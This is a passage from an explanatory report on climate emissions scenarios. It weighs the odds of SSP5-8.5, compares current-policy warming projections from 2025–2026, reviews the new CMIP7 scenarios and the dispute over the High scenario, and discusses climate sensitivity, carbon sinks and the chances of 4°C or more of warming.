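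The 1% is best understood as a round number for "very unlikely". It stays at 1% even in the optimistic version, which halves the weight on SSP3-7.0. Each of the seven scenarios' weights also covers similar emissions paths, so the 1% for SSP5-8.5 includes emissions somewhat below it.

### Why the estimates differ

The table puts the studies side by side. Results for emissions are in billion tonnes of CO2.

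| Study | Method | Policy assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen and colleagues | Survey and statistics of economic growth | Little or none | Over 35% chance of passing RCP8.5 concentrations |
| Capellán-Pérez and colleagues | Energy model with varying fuel supplies | None | 12% chance of reaching RCP8.5 |
| Liu and Raftery | Country-level trends | Paris pledges kept and continued | Median total of 2,100 for 2015–2100 |
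| Srikrishnan and colleagues, early version | Small model fitted to long-run data | No new policy | Under 1% chance of passing SSP5-8.5 |
| Srikrishnan and colleagues, published version | Same, matched to the 2019 fuel mix | No new policy | 90% range of 1,500–3,000 for 2020–2100 |
| Huard and colleagues | Runs of four integrated assessment models | No common assumption | SSP5-8.5 unlikely after 2050 |
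| Rennert and colleagues | Ten experts plus growth and population projections | May change | 0.03% chance of passing SSP5-8.5 emissions in 2100 |
| Moore and colleagues | Feedbacks between opinion, policy and technology | Part of the model | Warming of 1.8–3.6°C across five groups |
| Rebonato and colleagues | Carbon costs and maximum entropy | Uncertain | 8.5 W/m² unlikely but not negligible |
| Ho and colleagues | Pairwise comparisons by 66 experts | Mild at best | 3 of 66 medians in the SSP5 range |
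| Venmans and Carr | Review of published estimates | May change | 1% weight on SSP5-8.5 |

Policy is the most obvious difference, since the two highest figures assume almost none. But it can't account for the whole gap. Ho's experts cut their medians by 15 to 22 billion tonnes a year when they took the Paris Agreement into account, which is substantial but far from enough to turn a one-in-three chance into one in 3,000. Srikrishnan's published model, which assumes no new policy, also has a lower median total than the RFF projections, which allow for it. (Part of that difference probably arises because Srikrishnan's team left out land use.)

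Technology seems to matter more. Christensen's team studied growth and relied on other people's models for how clean the future economy would be. Capellán-Pérez's team studied what fuel would be available. None of the estimates above 5% include the past decade's collapse in solar and battery prices. The low ones include it in some form, because the researchers either matched their model to a recent fuel mix or asked experts who had watched prices fall. None of these studies both models solar panel prices in detail and lets people choose the cheapest energy, which would be the most useful approach.

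The assumed rate of economic growth has an effect in the same direction. If Christensen's distribution follows a bell curve, there is about a one-in-six chance that incomes grow at least as fast as in SSP5-8.5. Incomes almost never grow that fast in Srikrishnan's published model. Anyone who expects artificial intelligence to speed up growth, which Srikrishnan's team raised as a possibility, calling it automation, has reason to trust that model's growth assumptions less.

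In nearly every estimate that used data or judgments from about 2019 or later, SSP5-8.5 is either described as unlikely or given a probability of around 1% or below. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests, because they share many of their sources. Srikrishnan's team used Christensen's growth survey and Ho's emissions survey to fit their model, and Klaus Keller co-wrote both the Ho and the Srikrishnan papers. Sarofim's figures come directly from the RFF projections. Venmans and Carr relied on Pindyck, Ho and RFF when choosing their weights.

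Many of the experts surveyed had also helped build the scenarios. According to *The Social Cost of Carbon*, an appendix to the RFF study, the people interviewed included Riahi, who led the work on RCP8.5, and van Vuuren, who led the 2026 scenarios. About two-thirds of the experts at Ho's first meeting had worked on the SSPs, as had 78% at the third. Ho's team tested whether showing experts a chart of the SSPs had influenced them by leaving it out at the third meeting, and found no significant difference. But experts who had spent years building these scenarios would have known them without the chart. If the whole field underestimates something, such as the chance of a long breakdown in international cooperation, surveying more of its members will not reveal it.

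The evidence supports an unconditional chance of well under 5%, and probably under 1%, that emissions reach the level of SSP5-8.5 this century. Ten interviews are far too few to support an estimate as precise as 0.03%. The 35% estimate is conditional on there being no climate policy, and it relies on technology assumptions that have since proved wrong.

The same estimates imply a much higher chance of exceeding CMIP7 High, the scenario that replaced SSP5-8.5. Its total CO2 emissions are about half those of SSP5-8.5 and fall between those of SSP4-6.0 and SSP3-7.0. In the RFF projections, 26% of futures exceed the SSP4-6.0 total and 1.5% exceed the SSP3-7.0 total. Interpolating gives roughly a one-in-ten chance of exceeding CMIP7 High, or somewhat less if the RFF experts underestimated clean energy.

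## Current-policy projections and the scenarios adopted in 2026

The chance that emissions will exceed CMIP7 High depends largely on whether governments keep their climate policies. A current-policy projection assumes that they keep the policies they have and add none. Governments often change their policies, so the projection is a reference point for judging how much better or worse things could get, not a forecast.

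### How analysts make the projections

To make a current-policy projection, analysts estimate the emissions that each country's laws, standards, subsidies and carbon prices will lead to by about 2030 or 2035. They add up these national estimates and extend the total to 2100. Then they run the emissions through a simple climate model such as FaIR and report a central estimate of warming.

Total emissions in a current-policy projection depend more on how it is extended to 2100 than on the careful analysis of each country. In CMIP7 Medium, the scenario that extends the policies of 2025, CO2 emissions total 2,814 billion tonnes between 2024 and 2100. At today's rate, less than a fifth of that would be emitted by 2035. The rest would be emitted in decades for which hardly any government has made detailed plans.

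Modellers project emissions over those decades in several ways. Some freeze climate policies at their last known level, as Van Vuuren and colleagues did for the Medium scenario, while technology and policies in other areas continue to develop. Others assume that countries go on cutting emissions per dollar of income at the same pace. The second method usually gives less warming, because keeping up that pace would take new policies.

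Analysts also disagree about which policies count. The IEA's Current Policies Scenario includes only policies already in law or in force, and it is based on what the IEA's *Context and scenario design* calls a "generally cautious" view of how fast new energy technologies can spread. The IEA's Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet put into force, and leaves out pledges with no firm policy behind them.

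The IEA dropped the Current Policies Scenario after 2020, when it found such a future "difficult to imagine". It brought the scenario back in 2025 under pressure from the Trump administration, according to Hausfather's *Exploring newly released estimates of current policy warming* (The Climate Brink, 2025). The United States provides 14% of the agency's budget. The scenario can still be useful for showing what would happen if governments abandoned their plans, but the circumstances of its return are a good reason not to treat it as the IEA's best guess.

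### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Hausfather's article compared six sets of estimates from 2025. Central estimates of warming in 2100 ranged from 2.4°C, in a study by Jiang and colleagues, to 2.9°C, in the IEA's Current Policies Scenario. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated 2.8°C, and warming was 2.5°C in the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie and Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses governments' climate policies, both estimated 2.6°C.

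Hausfather also gave 2.6°C as the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimate, but UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected 2.8°C of warming under current policies. The difference is probably because UNEP's headline figures are usually levels that warming has about a two-in-three chance of staying below, and so are higher than the median.

The gap between 2.4°C and 2.9°C corresponds to roughly 1,250 billion tonnes of CO2, or nearly 30 years of emissions at today's rate. All these warming projections are central estimates. Climate Action Tracker's range for current policies is 2.2–3.4°C, more than twice as wide as the gap between the different groups' central estimates.

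The late-2026 updates have changed little:

- Climate Action Tracker's estimate went back up to 2.7°C, where it had stood from 2021 to 2024. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) attributes the rise mostly to revised historical data and better policy projections.
- UNEP's figure stayed at 2.8°C, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Its estimate for a world in which countries keep their pledges is 2.6°C, up from 2.3–2.5°C the year before.
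- The IEA's main scenarios also changed little, despite the oil and gas shock that followed the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the agency still sees the world on course for at least 2.4°C. The agency also thinks that CO2 emissions may have peaked in 2025 and that the shock could speed up the decline of oil and gas.

These groups share data and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. UNEP's 2026 report, for example, uses Climate Action Tracker's 2025 figures. Still, none of the central estimates comes near the 4.6°C of SSP5-8.5, and the differences between groups are much too small to close that gap.

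Even full delivery of the pledges would cut emissions by only 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035, compared with 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

### The seven new scenarios

The 2026 set starts from the policies of 2025 and covers what happens if countries weaken, keep or strengthen them. Unlike earlier sets, it contains no baselines.

ScenarioMIP described the seven scenarios in April with placeholder figures and released the actual emissions data on 1 September. The table uses the September data, which Hausfather ran through FaIR, and adds two older scenarios for comparison. CO2 figures are in billion tonnes and include land use. Negative numbers mean people remove more CO2 than they emit.

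| Scenario | What happens | CO2 in 2100 | Total CO2, 2024–2100 | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Countries roll back climate policy | 55 | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | Like High until mid-century, then deep cuts | −1 | 2,566 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 34 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Like Medium until about 2040, then cuts | −9 | 1,757 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
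| Low | Warming likely stays below 2°C | −9 | 673 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | Late cuts, then very large CO2 removal | −25 | 384 | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | The fastest cuts considered plausible | −6 | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |
| *SSP3-7.0 (older)* | | about 83 | 5,140 | 3.7°C |
| *SSP5-8.5 (older)* | | 126 | 7,600 | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2) |

The High scenario emits three-quarters as much CO2 as SSP3-7.0 over the century. The highest scenarios of the three previous generations all reached 4.6–4.9°C, so the top of the range has come down for the first time. The full climate models are still running the new scenarios and may produce somewhat different temperatures.

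The High and Medium scenarios differ much less before 2050 than after it. Warming passes 2°C in the 2040s in High and around 2050 in Medium. It passes 3°C in the 2080s in High and around 2110 in Medium.

Medium's 2.9°C is at the top of the range of current-policy estimates, level with the IEA's Current Policies Scenario and above Climate Action Tracker's 2.7°C. A high estimate is expected because Medium holds policy fixed for 75 years. Governments have generally strengthened their climate policies over the past two decades, so Medium probably assumes somewhat weaker policy than we will see, though policy can also weaken, as it recently has in the United States.

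Each of the seven marker scenarios came from a different integrated assessment model. GCAM produced High, for instance, and IMAGE produced Medium. Some of the difference between any two markers therefore reflects differences between models. Several teams wrote versions of each scenario, which researchers can use to check how much the choice of model matters.

The new scenarios also use updated population and income projections. The middle storyline now has 9.9 billion people in 2100, a billion more than before, and in most storylines average income in 2100 is 10–25% lower than in the original versions. The larger population raises projected emissions, while the lower income reduces them.

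At the low end, the designers concluded that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C. All the scenarios that later bring temperatures down depend on removing large amounts of CO2 from the air. In Low-to-Negative, people store about 1,750 billion tonnes underground by 2150, more than the prudent limit of 1,460 billion estimated in one recent study. ScenarioMIP has therefore kept a scenario at the low end that, like High, some experts would consider barely plausible.

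### How modellers built High

In the High scenario's storyline, nationalism and regional conflict lead countries to roll back climate policy. They focus on their own security and put up trade barriers, and people adopt energy-intensive lifestyles.

Van Vuuren and colleagues give some reasons why this could happen. People might oppose wind farms near their homes or worry about jobs in the fossil fuel industry. The prices of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries might also stop falling if countries restrict trade in materials that are scarce in some regions.

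Clean energy might not stay cheap everywhere after a policy rollback. Most of the world's solar panels and batteries come from China, and trade barriers could make them much more expensive elsewhere. Other countries could build their own factories over 75 years, though, so trade barriers are a better reason to expect a delay of a decade or two in the shift to clean energy than a permanent one.

Modellers tested two of the standard storylines for High, the rapid-growth world of SSP5 (also used in SSP5-8.5) and the fragmented world of SSP3, which has slow growth and a large population. Emissions were similar, and often slightly higher with SSP5. The designers chose SSP3 for High because poor and divided countries would find it harder to adapt, which makes the scenario more useful for studying severe risks. They used SSP5 for High-to-Low because a rich and cooperative world could plausibly change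 course and cut emissions fast.

High also needs considerably more fossil fuel than today's estimated reserves, though much less than estimated resources. Critics objected to RCP8.5 for the same reason, but High needs far less fuel than RCP8.5 does. Coal use in High reaches 1.5 times the 2025 level by 2100, whereas in RCP8.5 it grows roughly fivefold.

The High scenario's total emissions by 2100 are close to what they would be if the past decade's growth of 0.3% a year continued. But emissions would have to keep growing for another 75 years while the alternatives to fossil fuels continue to improve.

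### Is SSP3-7.0 implausible too?

Van Vuuren and colleagues name only one high scenario, SSP5-8.5, as implausible, but critics often say the same of SSP3-7.0. Pielke (2026), in *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?*, lists SSP3-7.0 with RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 as one of three retired baselines, all of which wrongly assumed a future dominated by coal.

If High is the upper limit of plausible emissions, and CO2 emissions over the century are about a third higher in SSP3-7.0, then SSP3-7.0 seems to be above the plausible range. Both scenarios are based on the SSP3 storyline, SSP3-7.0 on an earlier version of it. Average income in the storyline has hardly changed between versions, so the much lower emissions in High must come mainly from newer assumptions about energy.

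But the designers also wrote that there might be futures outside the range of their scenarios. Calling both SSP3-7.0 and SSP5-8.5 implausible hides a large difference in their odds. About 75 times as many of the RFF futures exceed the total emissions of SSP3-7.0 as exceed those of SSP5-8.5. Someone worried about catastrophic risk has good reason to keep paying attention to SSP3-7.0, even if it no longer belongs among the main scenarios for climate models.

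### The dispute over High

In the High scenario, coal supplies 27% of the world's energy in 2100, about the same share as now. Pielke considers this extreme and unlikely but plausible, but he objects to the scenario's carbon intensity (carbon per unit of energy).

His argument follows a 1995 paper by Jesse Ausubel, an environmental scientist at Rockefeller University. Ausubel showed that carbon intensity had been falling since the nineteenth century, long before climate policy, as people moved from wood and coal to oil, gas and nuclear power. In the IPCC's 1990 "business as usual" scenario, the decline stopped and reversed, which Ausubel called a "scenario of technical regression".

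Pielke extended Ausubel's data to 2024. Carbon intensity fell from 0.795 tonnes of carbon per kilowatt-year of energy in 1900 to 0.554 in 1990 and 0.516 in 2024. He calculates a long-run decline of 0.40% a year, which would bring carbon intensity to 0.370 in 2100. In the High scenario, it follows this trend until 2050 and then stops falling, so it is 0.471 in 2100, about 27% above the trend. Pielke finds this implausible on its face but says he would like to hear the justification. He also complains that the designers published no formal analysis of plausibility.

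The long-run trend is a weaker benchmark than it looks because the decline in carbon intensity has slowed. By Pielke's own figures, carbon intensity fell 0.40% a year between 1900 and 1990 but only about 0.21% a year between 1990 and 2024, partly because of China's coal boom. If the slower rate continued, carbon intensity would reach about 0.44 in 2100, and the High scenario would be only 7% above that. A pause of several decades in the decline would be unusual, but less so than a comparison with the whole period since 1900 suggests.

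Solar prices are a stronger argument against the stall, because they could make carbon intensity fall faster than in the past. The storyline for High partly answers this by assuming that trade barriers and a lack of interest hold back clean technology. That could explain slow progress in the 2030s and 2040s, but it doesn't obviously explain why progress would match the historical trend until 2050 and then stop.

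The dispute matters less for temperature than for economics. If carbon intensity in High kept falling at 0.40% a year after 2050, and energy use stayed the same, fossil emissions in 2100 would be about 42 billion tonnes instead of 53 billion. Over the half-century, the difference would add up to a little under 300 billion tonnes, enough to cause about 0.1°C of warming by 2100. Pielke would presumably reply that people use scenarios for much more than temperature. Economists use them to estimate the cost of climate policy, and regulators and litigants cite them, so the assumptions about technology matter as well as total emissions.

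One could also argue that High is too low. The RFF projections imply a 10% chance that emissions will exceed it. Even if the chance is only 3–5%, High is better described as a high scenario than as the limit of what could happen.

### How much of the change is real progress?

Warming in 2100 is about 1.7°C higher under SSP5-8.5 than under the Medium scenario. In a Skeptical Science article on the death of RCP8.5, Hausfather, Peters and the climate scientist Piers Forster estimate that only about 0.7°C of this gap reflects real progress.

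The figure of about 0.7°C is the average of all the baselines in the database for the IPCC's sixth assessment, about 3.5°C, minus the 2.8°C of the placeholder version of Medium. Using the final Medium scenario, at 2.9°C, gives 0.6°C.

Older projections suggest a somewhat larger fall in expected warming. Before the Paris Agreement of 2015, the IEA expected about 3.5°C of warming without further policy, and Climate Action Tracker expected 3.6°C. Climate Action Tracker's estimate is now 2.7°C, 0.9°C lower than eleven years ago.

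The three scientists acknowledge that nobody can know where emissions would have gone without the progress of the past fifteen years. They point out that some baselines had emissions as low as those in RCP4.5. If the world had been heading for one of those, recent progress would have made almost no difference to warming. If it had been heading for about 4°C, as many researchers believed in the late 2000s, progress would have lowered projected warming by about 1.1°C.

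The average baseline could also be biased. Researchers wrote many of these scenarios after solar power had started getting cheaper, so the average already includes some of the progress that the estimate is supposed to measure. This would make 0.7°C too low. But if the baselines also assume the growth in coal use that Ritchie and Dowlatabadi criticised in the previous generation of scenarios, 0.7°C may be too high.

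Ausubel and Pielke put much more weight on modelling errors and think the projections fell mainly because modellers corrected a mistake. In May 2026 Ausubel welcomed the retirement of what he called the "lunatic" high scenarios, 35 years after he had first objected to them. The 0.7°C estimate already reflects much of this criticism, since it attributes 1°C of the gap to the unrealistic starting point. The remaining dispute is over whether the more moderate baselines were also wrong.

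Even if the 0.7°C estimate is right, it is difficult to divide between policy and technology. Solar power became cheap partly because of research at Bell Labs and the US Department of Energy, and later because of subsidies in Germany and Japan and heavy investment in China. Some of these policies had little to do with climate. Clean energy would probably have become cheaper without the Paris Agreement, so the estimate doesn't measure how much that agreement achieved.

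### The political reaction

RCP8.5 became a political target before ScenarioMIP retired its successor. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", that criticised federal agencies for using RCP8.5 and described its assumptions as highly unlikely. The criticism of the scenario was largely fair, and some climate scientists had been making it for years.

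His May 2026 social media post went further and treated the scenario's retirement as an admission of error. ScenarioMIP, which retired it, instead cited cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emissions, all of which have changed since 2011.

Hausfather, Peters and Forster found it ironic that Trump criticised high-emissions scenarios while his administration was rolling back climate policy, restricting new clean energy and ordering old coal plants to stay open. If enough governments adopted similar policies, emissions would move towards the High scenario.

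Climate Action Tracker also reports rollbacks in Canada and New Zealand, but these have had little effect on its global estimate so far because progress elsewhere has offset them. Even a large country's retreat has a limited effect on its own. The project estimates that removing the US pledges, including the net-zero target, raises projected warming by 0.06–0.07°C. The collapse of climate policy in the High scenario would require many large emitters, including China, to retreat at once.

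## Strong warming from lower emissions

Emissions far below those of SSP5-8.5 could still warm the world by 4°C. Hausfather used the FaIR climate model to run Medium, the scenario that keeps the policies of 2025. The central estimate for warming in 2100 is 2.9°C, but one run in twenty goes above 3.9°C. All 841 runs use the same emissions. They differ mainly in climate sensitivity (how much warming a given amount of CO2 in the air causes) and carbon-cycle feedbacks (which affect how much of the emitted CO2 stays in the air).

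### Climate sensitivity

A doubling of CO2 traps about 3.9 extra watts per square metre. As the planet warms, it sends more heat back to space, and the warming stops once the extra loss equals the extra heat trapped. The feedback parameter is the extra heat lost per square metre for each degree of warming. If it is 1.3 watts, a doubling of CO2 warms the planet by 3°C. *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) uses this parameter to explain why estimates of future warming are so uncertain.

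Lowering this parameter changes sensitivity more than raising it by the same amount. At 1.8 watts per degree, sensitivity falls to 2.2°C, but at 0.8 watts it rises to 4.9°C. This is one reason ranges of warming extend further above the central estimate than below it. Clouds are the largest source of uncertainty, because they both reflect sunlight and trap heat, and scientists are unsure how these effects will change.

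In 1979 a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated a climate sensitivity of 1.5–4.5°C, and the IPCC gave the same range in 2013. Its sixth assessment narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C in 2021, with a best estimate of 3°C. Earlier assessments had relied heavily on the spread of climate model results, but the sixth combined several kinds of evidence, including cloud physics, the warming since industrialisation and the climates of the distant past. Satellite and other evidence that clouds amplify warming made low values hard to defend. The last ice age provided evidence against high values, because a very sensitive planet should have cooled by more than the roughly 6°C observed in climate reconstructions.

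The IPCC's wider "very likely" range for climate sensitivity is 2–5°C. It has high confidence in the lower end and only medium confidence in the upper end, so a sensitivity above 5°C is improbable but harder to rule out than one below 2°C.

### What the recent rapid warming adds

Some of the newest climate models have sensitivities above 5°C. The IPCC gave them less weight, largely because they warmed faster than the real world had in recent decades. Temperatures have since risen quickly, which has reopened the question of whether these models deserve less weight.

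Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf removed the estimated effects of known natural influences from the temperature record. *Significant acceleration of global warming since 2015* (2026), a statement from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, reports that they found warming of about 0.35°C per decade over the past ten years, compared with just under 0.2°C per decade between 1970 and 2015. Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015 study says* cites two lower estimates, both 0.27°C per decade, one of them from the climate scientist James Hansen.

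The acceleration is statistically clear only after adjusting for natural influences. In 2024 Claudie Beaulieu and her colleagues applied the same statistical method to unadjusted temperatures and found no detectable surge. Climate scientists writing on the blog RealClimate (2026) make the same point about unadjusted temperatures but attribute the adjusted trend fairly confidently to human activity.

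The highest recent estimate of the warming rate is 0.40°C per decade for 2011–2025. In *Big if True*, Sinclair (2026) advises caution about this estimate because the period includes the large temperature jump during the 2015–16 El Niño and follows a stretch of slow warming. He also cites the climate scientist Andrew Dessler, who thinks a firm conclusion would need about 30 years of data.

If warming continues from about 1.4°C today at 0.2°C per decade, it would reach 2.9°C in 2100, the same as in the Medium scenario, while at 0.35°C per decade it would reach about 4°C. But ten years of data are too few to justify extending the faster rate in a straight line to 2100, and RealClimate concludes that the acceleration changes projections "not much".

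Whether the recent acceleration in warming should change projections depends on its cause. One possible cause is cleaner air. Sulphur pollution reflects sunlight and brightens clouds, so cutting it reveals warming that the pollution had hidden. This boost ends when there is little pollution left to cut. Another possible cause is a strong cloud feedback, which would keep adding warming for as long as CO2 rises. According to *The 2025 state of the climate report* (2025), the acceleration is consistent with both.

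Earlier studies attributed about half of the recent increase in absorbed sunlight to falling pollution. Park and Soden (2025), in *Negligible contribution from aerosols to recent trends in Earth’s energy imbalance*, found almost no net effect. Pollution fell in the northern hemisphere, but wildfire smoke and volcanic particles in the southern hemisphere offset the effect. If they are right, clouds or natural variation must explain more of the trend, and a cloud feedback would point to a higher climate sensitivity.

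The pollution explanation is only partly reassuring, because if pollution hid a lot of past warming, greenhouse gases must have caused more warming than the temperature record shows. That also implies a more sensitive climate. Hansen uses this kind of reasoning to argue for a sensitivity of around 4.5°C, well above the IPCC's best estimate.

Direct studies of clouds disagree. Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi (2026), in *Recent cloud controlling factor analyses indicate higher climate sensitivity*, estimated the feedbacks of high and low clouds separately. Four months later, Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*, reached a lower estimate of sensitivity from observations of how much of the world's cloud is ice. Overall, the new work makes the upper half of the IPCC's range somewhat more credible,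 mainly by weakening one of the arguments against it, but does not yet justify replacing the range.

### How much carbon stays in the air

Land and ocean have absorbed more than half of the CO2 that people have emitted, but they will probably absorb a smaller share as emissions and temperatures rise. The IPCC's sixth assessment projected that they would absorb 70% of all emissions between 1850 and 2100 in SSP1-1.9, the scenario with the fastest cuts, and 38% in SSP5-8.5.

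The land and ocean carbon sinks have already weakened to some extent. Without that weakening, the CO2 concentration, then about 425 parts per million, would have been 8 parts per million lower, according to the 2025 Global Carbon Budget, as reported in Slashdot's *World Still On Track For Catastrophic 2.6C Temperature Rise, Report Finds*. In 2023 land absorbed unusually little carbon, probably because of El Niño and forest fires. That shows how much the sinks can vary, but a single year is weak evidence of a long-term trend.

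Models differ widely in how much carbon dioxide they project the land and ocean sinks will absorb. In a 2014 comparison led by the climate scientist Pierre Friedlingstein, eleven models calculated carbon dioxide concentrations from the emissions in RCP8.5. They averaged 985 parts per million in 2100, with a standard deviation of 97. One standard deviation in either direction changes the forcing by about half a watt per square metre, and warming by 2100 by roughly a quarter of a degree. Carbon-cycle feedbacks therefore add to the uncertainty from climate sensitivity, though they are a smaller source of it.

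The IPCC combined the two in a single figure, the warming caused by each 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. Its best estimate is 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27–0.63°C. Across that range, the 2,814 billion tonnes that the Medium scenario emits between 2024 and 2100 would cause 0.8–1.8°C of further warming from CO2 alone.

Permafrost could add further warming. As frozen soil thaws, microbes break down the plant remains in it and release CO2 and methane. The IPCC estimated that this would release about 65 billion tonnes of CO2 by 2100 per degree of warming, with a range of about 10 to 150 billion. At 3°C of warming, the central estimate comes to about 200 billion tonnes, enough to add roughly 0.1°C.

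### Why running models from emissions widens the range

If forests and soils absorb less CO2 in one climate model than in another, the same emissions leave more CO2 in the air and cause more warming, which weakens absorption further. Earlier CMIP rounds hid this difference by giving the models the same CO2 concentrations. For CMIP7, Van Vuuren and colleagues ask modelling centres to start from CO2 emissions where they can, so that each model calculates its own concentration.

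Van Vuuren and colleagues expect that giving models CO2 emissions instead of concentrations will produce a wider range of results that better reflects the real uncertainty. The models will still receive prescribed concentrations of methane and other long-lived gases. Centres whose models cannot simulate the carbon cycle will use a median estimate of the CO2 concentration, so their results will vary less. To measure the effect of the switch, Van Vuuren and colleagues ask the other centres to run the Medium scenario twice, once with CO2 emissions and once with CO2 concentrations.

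Under the new method, models calculate their own CO2 concentrations, which can drift away from measured ones. Van Vuuren and colleagues chose to leave these errors uncorrected because they show how well a model works. Some of the wider range will therefore come from model errors rather than real uncertainty about the climate.

Adding this widening to Hausfather's ranges would count much of the same uncertainty twice. FaIR already calculates concentrations from emissions, so his 2.2–3.9°C for Medium includes most of the uncertainty about the sinks. The switch makes the large climate models calculate concentrations the way simple ones like FaIR do.

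### Ten million simulated futures

Sarofim and colleagues estimated how much these uncertainties change the probability of very high forcing. They ran each of the 10,000 emissions futures in the RFF projections through 1,001 versions of FaIR and treated the 10,010,000 outcomes as equally probable. The RFF futures contain only CO2, methane and nitrous oxide, so the team filled in air pollution and minor gases from patterns in the IPCC's scenario database.

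Median forcing in 2100 is 5.1 W/m², with a 5th–95th percentile range of 3.3–7.1. The table shows the share of outcomes above several levels.

| Forcing above | In 2100 | In 2150 | In 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 W/m² | 0.53% | 6.9% | 20% |
| 7.0 W/m² | 7.2% | 22% | 32% |
| 6.0 W/m² | 25% | 37% | 43% |
| 4.5 W/m² | 68% | 65% | 62% |

The range of possible radiative forcing widens over time. After 2100, the chance of exceeding 4.5 W/m² falls slightly because people remove CO2 from the air in some futures, but the chance of reaching the highest levels rises because emissions continue in others.

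Only 1.2% of the RFF futures emit more CO2 in 2100 than SSP3-7.0, but 7.2% of the outcomes exceed 7 W/m². Moderately high emissions can cause that much forcing if carbon sinks are weak or methane lasts longer in the air than expected. These uncertainties also raise the odds of reaching 8.5 W/m². Adding an independent source of uncertainty nearly always makes extremes more likely, because there are more ways to reach them.

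Median projected warming in 2100 is 2.8°C, with a range of 1.7–4.2°C. Sarofim and colleagues found that uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions contributes more to this range than uncertainty about emissions themselves until the end of the century. Uncertainty about emissions contributes more only in the longer run. Better forecasts of coal use or solar prices would therefore remove less than half of the uncertainty about warming in 2100.

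The estimates have weaknesses. For 2150 and 2300, the RFF experts had to judge emissions more than a century ahead. This version of FaIR also leaves out permafrost, which makes the estimated odds too low. But most climate models reach about 8.9 W/m² by 2100 when they run SSP5-8.5, not 8.5, so the chance of matching those runs this century is below 0.5%.

### What the odds imply for high-forcing runs

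Sarofim and colleagues estimate that the probability of forcing reaching 8.5 W/m² is below their 1% cut-off in 2100 but well above it in 2150. They therefore urged CMIP7 to keep a scenario that reaches 8.5 W/m² in 2100, partly to represent conditions in the 22nd century. ScenarioMIP did not keep one, but it extended its scenarios and asks modelling centres to run all of them to 2150.

Even Sarofim and colleagues would not use 8.5 W/m² for every purpose. A city that builds its sea wall for the most extreme case may waste a lot of money or abandon land it could have kept. For such decisions, they suggest that 6 W/m², which has a 25% chance, might be a better choice.

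In August 2026 the Trump administration proposed removing most references to RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 from the Fifth National Climate Assessment, the US government's main report on climate impacts. Dessler (2026) formally objected in *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*, making a related argument that the emissions in these scenarios may be implausible but the temperatures are not. He ran SSP2-4.5 and SSP5-8.5 through the FaIR climate model, and 0.5% of the SSP2-4.5 runs ended up warmer than the median SSP5-8.5 run, which he puts at around 4°C.

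That is about four runs out of 841, which supports Dessler's claim that such temperatures are possible under moderate emissions, though "plausible" is a generous word for a one-in-200 chance. His practical argument is stronger. Researchers could study the worst case by running very sensitive models with moderate emissions, but few have, and most of what scientists know about a 4°C world comes from runs of RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5.

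### The odds of 4°C and 5°C

In an article of 1 September 2026, Hausfather calculates the chance of passing each level of warming if the world follows a given scenario. His later post gives different figures for 2150 (Hausfather (2026), in *My new NYT op-ed on climate change risk*).

| Scenario | Warming above | By 2100 | By 2150, article | By 2150, later post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 3°C | about 50% | – | 77% |
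| Medium | 4°C | 3% | 25% | about 30% |
| Medium | 5°C | – | – | 6% |
| High | 4°C | – | 60% | about 70% |
| High | 5°C | – | 20% | 30% |

Hausfather doesn't explain the difference, but it most likely comes from how he averaged temperatures. The article follows the IPCC's convention, in which the world passes a warming level when the 20-year average exceeds it. If a calculation stops in 2150, the last 20-year average is centred on about 2140, whereas the post probably gives the warming in 2150 itself.

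The numbers fit this explanation closely. In High, emissions of at least 55 billion tonnes of CO2 a year after 2100 add about a quarter of a degree of warming per decade. If warming in 2150 follows a bell curve, a 70% chance of exceeding 4°C and a 30% chance of exceeding 5°C imply a median of 4.5°C. Lowering the curve by a quarter of a degree, to represent 2140, gives 60% and 22%. The same calculation for Medium, which warms by about 0.1°C per decade, lowers 30% to 25%. The two sets of figures therefore describe the same runs about ten years apart, and neither is wrong.

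Under the High scenario, warming is much less likely to pass 4°C by 2100 than by 2150. The range for 2100 is 2.6–4.4°C, which implies a roughly 10–15% chance of passing 4°C by then. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the association of integrated assessment modellers, also warns that warming could exceed 4°C by 2100 in the new high-end scenario.

All these odds assume that the scenario comes true. They also refer to the global average, and land is warming about 50% faster than the planet as a whole.

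### The dispute over 2150

On 22 September 2026 the journalist David Wallace-Wells and Hausfather published an article in the *New York Times* titled "Climate Catastrophe Is Still on the Table". They accepted that RCP8.5 was being phased out as implausible, but argued that the warming once associated with it could still happen. They put the odds of 3°C at about even by 2100 and three in four by 2150, "according to conventional modeling of today's policies and pathways". They wrote that current policies give about a 25% chance of more than 4°C by 2150.

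Pielke replied the next day in *Fool Us Once* (Pielke, 2026), calling the article a "Trojan Horse" for bringing RCP8.5 back. He objected that the figures came from Hausfather's own runs of a simple model, though the article had described them as forecasts from the climate science community. His main argument was that the years after 2100 are not modelled futures. He also calculated that High emits about as much CO2 by 2150 as RCP8.5 does by 2100, so the similar temperatures are unsurprising.

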